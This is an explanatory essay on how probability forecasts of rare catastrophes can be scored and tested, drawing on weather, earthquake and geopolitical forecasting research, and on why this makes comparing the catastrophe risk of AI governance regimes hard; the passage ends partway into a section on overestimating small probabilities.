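# Testing forecasts of rare catastrophes, and what this means for comparing AI governance regimes

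## What does it mean to test a forecast of a catastrophe?

People who propose rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often defend them with a forecast. They argue that licensing the most capable systems, requiring outside audits of them or signing an international treaty would make a catastrophe less likely. A governance regime is a package of such rules, together with the bodies and means of enforcement that go with them. Even when its supporters give no numbers, they are claiming that the probability of catastrophe is lower with the regime than without it. "Catastrophe" covers a range of outcomes. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who studies such forecasts, explains that his team asked separately about human extinction and about what they called catastrophic risk.

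A single probability forecast is hard to prove wrong. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, neither rain nor a dry day refutes her. Testing her requires a record of many forecasts, each paired with what happened. Statisticians learned much of what they know about such records from weather forecasting, where there is a new outcome to check every day.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. For example, it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain. She discriminates if she gives higher probabilities to the days when it rains than to the days when it does not. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates the difference with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both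 are calibrated, since it rains on half of the days that get 50%, but only the first discriminates. A forecaster who said 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one would discriminate perfectly but be miscalibrated, because it would rain on all of the 75% days and none of the 25% days.

The forecaster who says 50% every day is stating the base rate, which is how often events of a kind have happened in the past. Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread the probability over the possible outcomes instead of concentrating it. A resident deciding whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow learns from her only how often it has rained in the past, which he could have looked up in an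 almanac.

A forecaster can be calibrated without even knowing the base rate. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra, which shows that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that calibration alone therefore cannot distinguish true expertise from an uninformative procedure.

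### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

A score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. The Brier score is the average of (p − x)² over the forecaster's record, where p is the probability the forecaster stated and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), using ten actual forecasts, three of which were followed by rain. He added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the result. Halved to match the formula above, the forecasts' score was 0.095. A forecaster who gave the base rate of 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and one who wrongly put the base rate at 20% and said that every time would have scored 0.22. Forecasts have to score below 0.21 to show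 skill in telling one day from another, because always giving the base rate takes no such skill.

Without such a baseline, a score is easy to misread, and the rarer the event, the easier it is to misread. If something happens 1% of the time, a person who always says 1% will average 0.0099 in the long run, and a person who always says "never" will average 0.0100. Both scores look much better than those of the rain forecasts, though neither person knows anything about any particular case. The verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives forecasts of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of high quality but little value.

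The logarithmic score, in the form used here, is also a penalty, equal to −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it does not. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) explains that some authors reverse the signs so that higher is better, which makes no substantive difference. Both scores are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets her best score, on average, by stating what she believes.

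Under the Brier score, a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is q and reports p. Her expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Her report doesn't affect the first term. The second is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q in either direction. The logarithmic score also gives her the lowest expected penalty when p equals q. Raising p slightly lowers her penalty if it rains and increases it if it stays dry, and these two effects, weighted by her belief, cancel exactly when p equals q.

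Sensible-looking scores can fail this test. Jolliffe and Stephenson's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* considers a score that uses the absolute difference between p and x instead of its square. Under that rule, anyone who thinks an event is less likely than not gets the best expected score by forecasting 0%. A forecaster who believed there was a 1% chance of catastrophe would therefore improve her expected score by reporting 0% instead.

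The two proper scores behave quite differently on small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 1% chance, another gave it 0.5%, and it happened. Their Brier penalties are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.990. Their logarithmic penalties, using natural logarithms, are about 4.6 and 5.3. A forecast of 0% would get a Brier penalty of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty.

Forecasters do sometimes rule out events that then happen. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) compare day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its logarithmic score was infinite because at least once it had given zero probability to what then happened. Dimitriadis and colleagues also quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who found it unacceptable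 to treat it as "an unforgivable sin" when a forecaster calls something extremely improbable impossible. He may well be right about solar flares, but treating the error this severely is easier to defend for catastrophes, since people who think a disaster is impossible have no reason to prepare for it.

### Where the forecasts come from

Probabilities of catastrophe come mainly from experts, superforecasters and prediction markets. Experts are specialists in the subject, and researchers often collect their estimates through expert elicitation, a structured procedure of questions and sometimes discussion. Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run questions. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at three cents, observers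 read the price as a probability of about 3%.

Experts and superforecasters disagree about the risks from AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, as Hadshar and the institute describe. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts. A government that wants to use these forecasts therefore has to decide whose to use, and would want a way to test them.

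### Regime A and regime B

A forecaster from any of these groups might claim that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year under regime A and 0.5% a year under regime B. Regime B might, for example, add licensing and inspections to A. The relative risk, which is the risk under B divided by the risk under A, is 0.5. The absolute reduction is half a percentage point a year.

If the yearly chances stayed the same for a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63% under A and about 39% under B. A government that believed the forecaster would give up a lot to have B, so it matters what evidence could show that she is right.

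Three difficulties stand in the way. They are worth keeping apart, because a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

**The event is very rare.** A rain forecaster can check a forecast every day, and it rains on a good share of those days. Someone who forecasts AI catastrophe will, if her numbers are correct, see no catastrophe in almost every year. If she gives a 1% chance under A, her Brier penalty after a quiet year is 0.0001, while a rival who said "never" has a penalty of zero. The rival therefore scores better until a catastrophe happens. It would take many years of outcomes to tell a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk.

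There is also no obvious base rate. Forecasters usually get one from a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the one in question. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes a spectrum of how well past events guide forecasts. For a coin toss, they are a highly reliable guide. For car accidents, estimates might vary by 20% or so with the choice of past data, which insurers can tolerate. For geopolitical events, the right choice is much less clear. In 2015, a Greek exit from the euro had no precedent, but an analyst could also have treated it as an instance of some broader class of events. An AI catastrophe is at the far end of this spectrum, if it belongs there at all. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that many risks from the most advanced AI are unanticipated as well as unobserved. Analysts therefore have trouble even listing the events to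 which they would assign probabilities.

**We can observe a country under A or under B, but never under both in the same years.** This matters because the forecaster's claim is about what an institution does. If the country adopts B, every year that follows provides evidence about the 0.5% forecast for B, but the 1% forecast for A describes a world that nobody will observe. More data would not solve this. Even if serious AI accidents happened every week, analysts could count them very precisely under B but would still have no count for the same country in the same years under A.

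Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, have terms for the two halves of such a claim. A forecast is observationally correct if it is right about the courses of action that may in fact follow it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about those that will not. Outcomes can only ever bear on the observational half. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept the point for their own proposals: conjectures about how things would have gone under another policy can never be objectively resolved. (A forecasting question resolves when someone can settle its outcome as yes or no.)

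For policy, the part of the forecast that matters is how much a measure would change the risk. Karger and colleagues want forecasters to estimate the probability of disaster without a measure minus the probability with it, because halving a threat of 1 in 1,000 is worth more than halving one of 1 in 100,000. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that decision-makers have historically neglected forecasts partly because the forecasts failed to show how decisions affect outcomes. A forecast of the risk given that a country adopts a particular regime does not by itself show the regime's effect, since the country might adopt it because the danger has grown.

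**The outcome is known late, or the forecast itself changes it.** Karger and colleagues observe that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve, and by then the time to act may have passed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger says one reason to collect forecasts now is that a written record lets others follow how beliefs about risks and policies change. That record will help someone checking the forecasts in 2060, but a legislature that has to vote next spring can't use it to see how accurate they were.

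Anyone who tests a forecast by waiting also assumes that the forecast won't affect the outcome. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a traffic service that predicts an empty road, which then fills up because drivers switch to it. In Boeken and colleagues' Covid-19 example, officials who believe a forecast of rising cases impose social distancing, which keeps cases low and makes the forecast wrong.

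The same thing can happen with the two regimes. Suppose lawmakers will replace A with B only if the published risk for the coming year is 1% or more. If the forecaster publishes 1%, they adopt B, and the risk is 0.5%. If she publishes 0.5%, they keep A, and the risk is 1%. No number she publishes can be correct. Boeken and colleagues call this the prophet's dilemma.

A published forecast can still be correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 1954 result, by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon, that at least one forecast will come true after publication if the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps. For example, if lawmakers tightened enforcement gradually, so that the risk fell steadily from 1% at a forecast of zero to 0.5% at a forecast of 1%, a forecast of about 0.67% would be correct. Alternatively, the forecaster can publish both numbers, 1% under A and 0.5% under B. If her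 announcement affects the risk only through the choice of regime, both can be right whatever the lawmakers do, although events will test only one of them.

Scoring has the same problem. Boeken and colleagues note that most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the event, and they quote a 1956 paper that states this outright. This assumption is harmless for rain forecasts, but people who publish probabilities of an AI catastrophe generally hope that lawmakers will read them and act, which could change whether the catastrophe happens.

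## How many outcomes does it take to test a small probability?

Suppose that forecasts don't affect events, and that we have a long list of similar yes-or-no questions about disasters. Alice gives each disaster a 1% chance and Bob gives each one 5%, about the same gap as between superforecasters and experts in 2024 on the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. An observer wants to know how many questions must resolve before she can tell whether Alice or Bob is right.

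An observer who assumes that either Alice or Bob is right can start with even odds and update them after every question. Each update multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave the outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. When a disaster doesn't happen, the odds move in Alice's favour by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, because she gave that outcome 99% and Bob gave it 95%. When a disaster happens, the odds move in Bob's favour by a factor of 0.05/0.01, or 5. One disaster therefore cancels the effect on the odds of about 39 questions in which nothing happened.

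### From odds to a number of questions

The logarithmic score keeps the same account by addition: Bob's total penalty minus Alice's is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds have moved towards Alice. If the true chance is p and a rival says q, the rival's penalty exceeds that of a forecaster who says p by an average, per question, of

D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If Alice is right, p is 0.01 and q is 0.05. The first term is 0.01 × (−1.609) and the second is 0.99 × 0.0412, so D is 0.0247. The logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 in Alice's favor, or about 95% confidence that she is right, takes about 3.00 / 0.0247 ≈ 120 questions. If Bob is right, D is 0.0413, and reaching the same odds in his favor takes about 73 questions.

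With forecasts of 0.1% and 0.5%, the ratio between them is the same as before, but D falls to 0.0024 if the lower figure is true, so the observer needs about 1,250 questions. For small probabilities, D is close to p(r − 1 − log r), where r is q/p, so dividing both forecasts by ten multiplies the number of questions by about ten. On average, 120 questions at 1% and 1,250 at 0.1% both contain about 1.2 disasters, so the observer has to wait about as long as it takes for one disaster to happen.

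It takes more disasters to tell apart forecasts that are closer together. If the true risk is 0.5% a year and a rival forecast is 1%, the figures used above for regimes B and A, the observer needs about 1,900 independent years and should expect nearly ten catastrophes in that time. Comparing two institutions takes even longer than testing two forecasts of one risk.

These are averages, and the result of any one run depends a good deal on luck. The table shows the possible results for Alice and Bob on 120 independent questions.

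| Disasters in 120 questions | Chance if Alice is right | Chance if Bob is right | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.2% | 141 to 1 for Alice |
| 1 | 36% | 1.3% | 27 to 1 for Alice |
| 2 | 22% | 4.2% | 5 to 1 for Alice |
| 3 | 9% | 8.7% | about even |
| 4 or more | 3% | 86% | at least 5 to 1 for Bob |

If Alice is right, there is about a one-in-three chance that the odds in her favour will still be well short of 20 to 1 after all 120 questions.

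A cleverer statistic is unlikely to help much. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that, for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses, no test with the same false-alarm rate is more likely to detect the truth than the likelihood-ratio test. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that comparing forecasters by their logarithmic scores is nearly the same test. They also tested scores that other statisticians had designed to emphasise extreme outcomes. In their simulation, the truth was a normal distribution and the rival forecast had heavier tails, giving more probability to extreme values. They chose the sample sizes so that about five observations would fall in the region of interest. When that region was far out in the tail, the plain logarithmic score detected the better forecast much more often than the specialised scores.

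### Why correlated questions count for fewer

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, so that knowing the answer to one doesn't help predict the answer to another. The questions wouldn't be independent if they were about whether each of 120 countries will have a banking collapse next year. A worldwide crisis could cause dozens of collapses at once, and there may be no collapses without such a crisis.

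In the extreme case, either all 120 countries collapse together or none does. A quiet year is then a single outcome, and it multiplies the odds in Alice's favour by 1.04. An observer who treated the countries as independent would multiply 120 such factors and conclude that the odds were 141 to 1. After a crisis, she would make the same mistake in the other direction by multiplying 120 factors of 5.

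Most cases lie in between. If the differences between the two forecasters' scores have a correlation of c for every pair of questions, the average difference over n questions is as uncertain as an average over n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With 120 questions and a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine. Adding more questions of the same kind can never raise the figure above ten. A list of questions about AI disasters in different countries would have a similar limit if a fault in one widely used system could cause all of them.

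Questions can also overlap in time. If a forecaster states every January the chance of a catastrophe within ten years, successive forecasts share nine years. Seventy years of such questions contain only seven decades that don't overlap. For records like this, economists often use the Diebold-Mariano test, which Lerch and colleagues describe. It divides the average difference between two forecasters' scores by an estimate of that average's uncertainty, which includes the covariances between differences at nearby dates. When these covariances are positive, the average difference must be larger to be statistically significant. This guards against overconfidence, but it doesn't add to the information in the overlapping questions.

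### Ten thousand places where an earthquake might happen

Seismologists get many outcomes from a rare kind of event by dividing a region into bins of space, time and magnitude. A bin might cover a square of 0.1 degrees of latitude and longitude over five years. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international group, uses these bins to test forecasting models against later earthquakes. Each model gives the probability of at least one earthquake in each bin, and the group compares the models' average scores.

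Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, examined which scores are suitable for this when nearly every bin stays empty. Much of their analysis uses a true probability of 0.001. They chose it because seismologists had estimated a similar chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck there in 2009.

A forecast of the true probability gets the best average score under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, but the two rules rank wrong forecasts differently. Under the Brier rule, an error adds an expected penalty equal to the square of the forecast's distance from the true probability. A forecast of zero therefore scores the same on average as a forecast of twice the true probability, and better than any higher forecast. If the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1%, someone who forecasts 0% will on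 average beat someone who forecasts 0.3%.

Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of "never" would score worse than 0.3%, because ruling out an event that happens carries an infinite penalty. This score depends more on the ratio between forecast and truth than on the difference. Suppose the true probability is 1% and two forecasts are 0.1% and 2%. The Brier score ranks the tenfold underestimate slightly ahead of the twofold overestimate, because 0.1% is nearer to 1%. Under the logarithmic score, the underestimate's expected penalty, beyond what a forecast of 1% would incur, is about four and a half times the overestimate's.

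Serafini and colleagues think the choice of scoring rule should depend on what the forecasts are for. If officials will broadcast an alarm when the probability passes some threshold, overconfidence may lead to deaths, and the logarithmic score is perhaps the right one. Where overconfidence is less dangerous, the Brier score may be good enough. Forecasts of catastrophe seem closer to the alarm case. However, logarithmic penalties have no upper limit, so a few surprising events can decide the ranking of forecasters whose long records are otherwise similar.

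The Brier and logarithmic scores both need a lot of data. Serafini and colleagues calculated how often each would pick the correct forecaster out of two, using 10,000 independent bins that each have the same probability of an earthquake. One forecaster gives a probability of 0.001 for every bin, and the other gives a third of that. A forecaster wins only if a confidence interval for the expected difference in score excludes zero. If 0.001 is correct, about ten bins should have an earthquake, but the chance of no winner is still 79% under the Brier score and 70% under the logarithmic score. When there is a winner, it is almost always the correct forecaster. If the lower probability is correct, the chance of no winner is about 85% under both scores.

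These results look much worse than the ones for Alice and Bob. If 0.001 is true and the observer sees the expected ten earthquakes, the likelihood ratio is about 75 to 1 in favour of the correct forecaster. The results differ because the likelihood ratio is based on the assumption that one of the two forecasts is exactly right, while the confidence interval is used to judge which is closer to the truth when both may be wrong. Ten earthquakes in 10,000 bins fit a true probability of 0.001, but they also fit one of 0.0006, which is about halfway between the forecasts. We can't assume that one of two forecasts of an AI catastrophe is exactly right, so the 120 questions in the earlier calculation are best read as a minimum.

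Serafini and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,000, 5,000 and 20,000 bins. With 2,000, the expected number of earthquakes is only two, so the test is unlikely to reach a conclusion. With 20,000, by the same method, the logarithmic score has roughly an even chance of identifying the forecaster who says 0.001 when she is right.

Serafini and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation. They treated an existing five-year forecast for Italy, with 8,993 squares and a different probability in each, as the truth. They simulated earthquakes from it and compared its scores with those of versions that multiplied every probability by the same number. They also tested a common shortcut, which assumes that score differences follow a normal distribution. It worked tolerably well for the logarithmic score, where 95% intervals contained the true difference between 88% and 96% of the time. For the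 Brier score, the intervals were sometimes too narrow and sometimes too wide, and they advise against using the shortcut. They add that real earthquakes cluster, so outcomes in different squares are not independent and these methods understate the uncertainty.

### A score that rewards disagreement

In some of the Collaboratory's experiments, researchers had ranked models with a different rule, the parimutuel gambling score. It treats forecasters as gamblers who divide a common pot. If m is the average of all the forecasts for a bin, a forecaster who said p receives p/m − 1 when an earthquake happens and (1 − p)/(1 − m) − 1 when none does. The rewards in each bin add up to zero.

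Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is improper when three or more forecasters take part. If the true probability is t, a forecaster's expected reward is

(p − m)(t − m) / (m(1 − m)).

When the group's average is too high, t − m is negative, and a forecaster gains by going further below the average, even if she goes below the truth. Suppose the truth is 0.001 and three forecasters say 0.001, 0.004 and zero. The average is about 0.0017. The forecaster who is exactly right can expect a reward of about 0.00027 per bin, while the one who says an earthquake is impossible can expect about 0.00067. If the average were too low, the score could instead reward forecasters for exaggerating the probability.

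When only two forecasters are scored directly against each other, the gambling score is proper and on average ranks them as the Brier score does. But researchers had also scored models one at a time against a common reference model and then compared the results, which makes the score improper again. In the example with 10,000 bins, suppose the true probability is 0.001 and the reference forecast is 0.005. A forecaster who says a third of 0.001 then has a 33% chance of winning, while the correct forecaster has a chance of less than one in 10,000. More data would make this worse, because the errors come from the score rather than chance. The Brier and logarithmic scores avoid the problem because each forecaster's score depends only on her own forecast and the outcome.

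### Scoring only the disasters

People often judge forecasters by waiting for a disaster and then asking who predicted it, without collecting a full record. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, journalists paid great attention to the economists who had foreseen it. After the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, prosecutors put Italian seismologists on trial for failing to warn the public. A court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. In 2015 Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists but upheld a two-year sentence for the official.

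If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe has happened, the best strategy is always to predict one. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. In a century with one disaster, a forecaster who said 1% every year has a Brier penalty of 0.98 for the year of the disaster, and a forecaster who said 100% every year has a penalty of zero. Over the whole century, the first forecaster's average penalty is 0.0099 and the second's is 0.99.

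The problem is just as serious for forecasts of quantities. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases in which the outcome was partly predictable. A perfect forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance, an uninformed one knew only the long-run average, and an "extremist" added a large constant to the perfect forecast. Over all the cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster, 0.99 for the uninformed one and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12, 4.30 and 1.61, so the extremist did best. The extremist also came first when the forecasters gave full probability distributions and were scored on the same 5%. The effect weakened as outcomes became more predictable and disappeared when the perfect forecaster could come close to the actual value. Catastrophes are presumably hard to predict, so the effect would apply to them.

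An observer can safely select cases by their forecast, because the forecaster chose the probability before anyone knew the outcome. For example, the observer can take all the years to which someone gave a 5% chance of disaster and count how many disasters followed.

Choosing cases by a mixture of forecasts and outcomes is riskier than it looks. Taggart (2021) shows this in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* with an imagined weather agency that has two systems for forecasting rain. System A is automatic and cheap. The people who run System B see A's forecast before they issue their own, and claim to do better in heavy rain. The agency will close B unless it beats A on the heavy-rain cases, so the agency has to decide which cases count as heavy rain.

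If the test counts only hours with at least 20 mm of rain, B's staff score best by forecasting as if they already knew that at least 20 mm would fall. If it counts hours for which either system forecasts at least 20 mm, they can add a favourable case by raising a lower forecast to 20 mm whenever they expect that figure to beat A's. They can use similar tricks if the test counts hours in which either the forecasts or the rain reached 20 mm. If only A's forecasts decide which hours count, B's staff cannot influence the selection, but A's developers can prevent any further comparison by capping their forecasts at 19.9 mm.

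The remedy is to score every case with a rule that gives more weight to the extremes. For probability forecasts, one such rule is to compute the Brier score for the stated chance of exceeding each threshold above some high level, then add up the scores. This also penalizes a forecaster who gives a high chance of extreme rain on a day that turns out dry. When Lerch and colleagues applied this rule to their three forecasters, the penalties were 0.018 for the perfect one, 0.019 for the uninformed one and 0.575 for the extremist. They saw no obvious equivalent for forecasts that consist of a single number, but Taggart later supplied one. For a yes-or-no question about catastrophe, an observer can simply score every year, including the many without a catastrophe, though she will learn very little from each of those.

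### Forecasting how bad it will be

Some forecasts concern the size of a disaster as well as its probability. For example, a forecaster might give a distribution for the number of deaths in the next pandemic. The tail of that distribution, which describes how quickly the probability falls as deaths rise, may matter most for policy.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper scoring rule can reliably detect an error in the tail of a forecast. For any true distribution and any proper score, they mix a small amount of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. The resulting forecast has too heavy a tail, but its expected score can be made as close to the best possible as one likes.

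Suppose the true chance of damage above x is e^(−x), which falls very fast as x grows. A forecaster uses this distribution but gives a weight of one in a million to another, in which the chance is 1/x². She overstates the chance of damage above 30 by a factor of about 12,000. Yet she still gives every level of damage at least 99.9999% of its correct probability density, so her logarithmic penalty exceeds that of the correct forecast by at most about one millionth per outcome on average. An observer would need at least about three million outcomes to reach odds of 20 to 1 against her.

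Some questions about tails have no suitable score even in principle. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no scoring function gives the true worst possible loss a uniquely best expected score. Suppose an insurer believes that a flood can cost at most £1 billion, then accepts a one-in-a-trillion chance of a £10 billion flood. Her worst case is now ten times larger, but her distribution of losses has barely changed. Expected scores change smoothly with the distribution, so they can't track this jump in the worst case.

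The paper's title may suggest more than the theorem covers. The theorem doesn't apply to the probability of a single yes-or-no event, for which the Brier and logarithmic scores still reward honest reports. A tournament can therefore score forecasts of the probability that more than 10% of humanity will die and, separately, of the probability of extinction, although nobody could do the scoring if extinction occurred. Brehmer and Strokorb also note that less extreme features of a distribution, such as the loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded, are easier to handle. Even then, scores can vary so much that practical samples are too small. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on machine-learning forecasts, likewise notes that some tail properties have no suitable score and that rare events can need large samples even when a suitable score exists.

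Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that the theorem still applies to several scores used together. They propose checking the calibration of the tail directly, with two tests. The occurrence test divides the number of outcomes that exceeded a high threshold by the number the forecasts implied, so a ratio near one is good. The severity test checks whether the outcomes above the threshold were distributed as forecast. Both tests are necessary. For example, a forecaster who overstates the probability of every extreme outcome a hundredfold, but gets their relative probabilities right, will pass the severity test and fail the occurrence test.

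The method can find faults that an average score hides. Allen and colleagues applied it to 81,548 one-day-ahead forecasts of rain at 112 stations in central Europe. They compared two statistical corrections to a weather model's output, one based on a logistic distribution and the other on a distribution designed for extremes. The logistic version's average score was about 1% better, but its tails were too light and it was badly miscalibrated for heavy rain. The other version was much better calibrated for heavy rain, although formal tests still found some discrepancies in severity at 5 and 10 mm and in the number of exceedances at 15 mm.

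Allen and colleagues have no single formal test that combines the two checks for tail calibration, and their framework cannot be used to rank two miscalibrated forecasts. As with ordinary calibration, a forecaster can pass the checks by always giving the long-run distribution. A higher threshold is closer to the events of interest but leaves fewer observations above it. In the rain study, about 0.5% of days exceeded the highest threshold, which still left roughly 400 cases.

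For an AI catastrophe there may be no cases above the threshold. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance every year for 80 years and nothing happens. Her forecasts implied 0.8 catastrophes, so the ratio for occurrence is zero. That doesn't show her forecasts were wrong, because if they were all right and the years were independent, there was still a 45% chance of no catastrophe. Forecasts of severity can't be tested until the first catastrophe occurs.

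## How well do people judge small probabilities when outcomes can be counted?

Forecasters have given low probabilities to many events less drastic than a catastrophe, and the outcomes of these events can be counted. From 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency, sponsored a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether North Korea would test another nuclear weapon and whether a particular cardinal would become pope. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed three years of the tournament, in which 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions.

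Each forecast counted as right if the outcome the forecaster thought most likely happened. On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure of being right, and they were right 63.3% of the time. The gap was larger when they were very confident. Forecasters claimed to be certain in 7.8% of the forecasts, or about 38,600, but only 84% of these came true. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time.

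These figures also apply to low probabilities, because most of the questions had two possible outcomes, and anyone who gave 95% to one gave 5% to the other. If the two-outcome questions were like the rest, outcomes with a forecast of 5% happened about 10% of the time. When forecasters were certain, an outcome they had ruled out happened 16% of the time.

So these forecasters seem to have underestimated unlikely outcomes. But IARPA wanted difficult questions, and it rejected events that it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. Anyone who forecast 2% was therefore disagreeing with IARPA, and if IARPA had judged the chances well, the forecast would often be too low. A fair test of 2% forecasts would need many events that really are that unlikely.

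The most confident forecasts were least reliable soon after a question opened, when forecasters had little information. Forecasters did better with an hour of training that warned them about overconfidence and taught them to start from how often similar things had happened. Among people who worked alone, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.3 percentage points without the training and by 2.0 points with it. For trained people who worked in teams, the gap was 0.7 points. Two or three years of practice made no difference to calibration.

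### Correcting the numbers afterwards

An analyst can also use a forecaster's record to recalibrate her forecasts, replacing each probability she states with how often events happened when she stated it in the past. In the IARPA data, this would change "certain" to 84%, lowering the average Brier penalty on those forecasts from 0.16 to about 0.13 and the average logarithmic penalty from infinity to 0.44. Changing 95% to 90% would lower the Brier penalty by only 0.0025.

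For much smaller probabilities, the analyst has to extrapolate. Suppose she knows that events a forecaster gives a 5% chance happen 10% of the time, and she wants to correct a forecast of 0.1%. She could multiply the odds by 2.1, which gives about 0.2%, or shrink the logarithm of the odds by a quarter, which gives nearly 0.6%. Both corrections turn 5% into 10%, so she can't choose between them from the record at 5%. She would need a record of forecasts near 0.1%, which means thousands of questions.

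Averages of many people's forecasts may need the opposite correction. Moore and colleagues describe methods from their own research group that push such averages towards 0% or 100%. Each forecaster has only some of the relevant information, so the average can be closer to 50% than their combined information justifies. Doubling the logarithm of the odds, for example, would turn an average of 5% into 0.3%. An analyst who reads that experts put the chance of some disaster at 5% therefore needs to know how that number was produced before she can tell whether to raise or lower it.

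### Events that happen before the deadline

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has a larger set of questions, including many with distant deadlines. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, collected 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had resolved by August 2024. Of these questions, 35 had deadlines after that month. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021.

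A question about whether an event will happen by a deadline can resolve as yes on any day before then, but as no only at the deadline. Until the deadline, the record of resolved questions includes events that have happened but not those that never will, so accurate forecasts look too low.

Suppose a website opens 1,000 questions with a one-year deadline and 1,000 with a ten-year deadline, and forecasters correctly give each event a 5% chance of happening by its deadline. After two years, all the one-year questions have resolved, and the event happened in about 50 of them. If the risk is constant, about ten of the ten-year events have happened too, and the other 990 questions are still open. The event has therefore happened in about 60 of the 1,010 resolved questions, or 5.9%. Counting only resolved questions would make the forecasters seem to have underestimated the risk.

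Lehmann found the same effect when he simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Her forecasts looked too low until the last deadline had passed. In the Metaculus data, including the 35 early questions raised the frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for given forecasts. This is an average over the whole probability scale, and the effect on the lowest forecasts may differ. A shift of that size would hardly matter for a forecast of 50%, but it is larger than a forecast of 1%.

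Earthquake forecasts have the same problem. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in parts of California over the next 30 years. It gave the area near Ridgecrest less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7, and one of magnitude 7.1 struck there in 2019. People who notice only the earthquakes that have already happened will think the probabilities were too low, but nobody can fully check them until 2038.

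The simplest remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if it has already resolved. Metaculus adjusts for the bias in its public track record. Lehmann argues that it is better to ask for a separate probability for each year, so that observers can check the forecasts up to any date. This matters for forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100, because before that year such a question can enter the record only if the catastrophe happens. The bias can also make forecasters who overestimate rare events look well calibrated, because the missing cases are all ones in which nothing happened.

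### 5% or 1 in 15 million

People may overestimate rare events, at least when asked about them. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* sets out the Forecasting Research Institute's plans after its 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It explains that people usually treat the probability of very unlikely events as zero, but give these events too much weight once a question makes them think about them. Survey questions about human extinction could have this effect.

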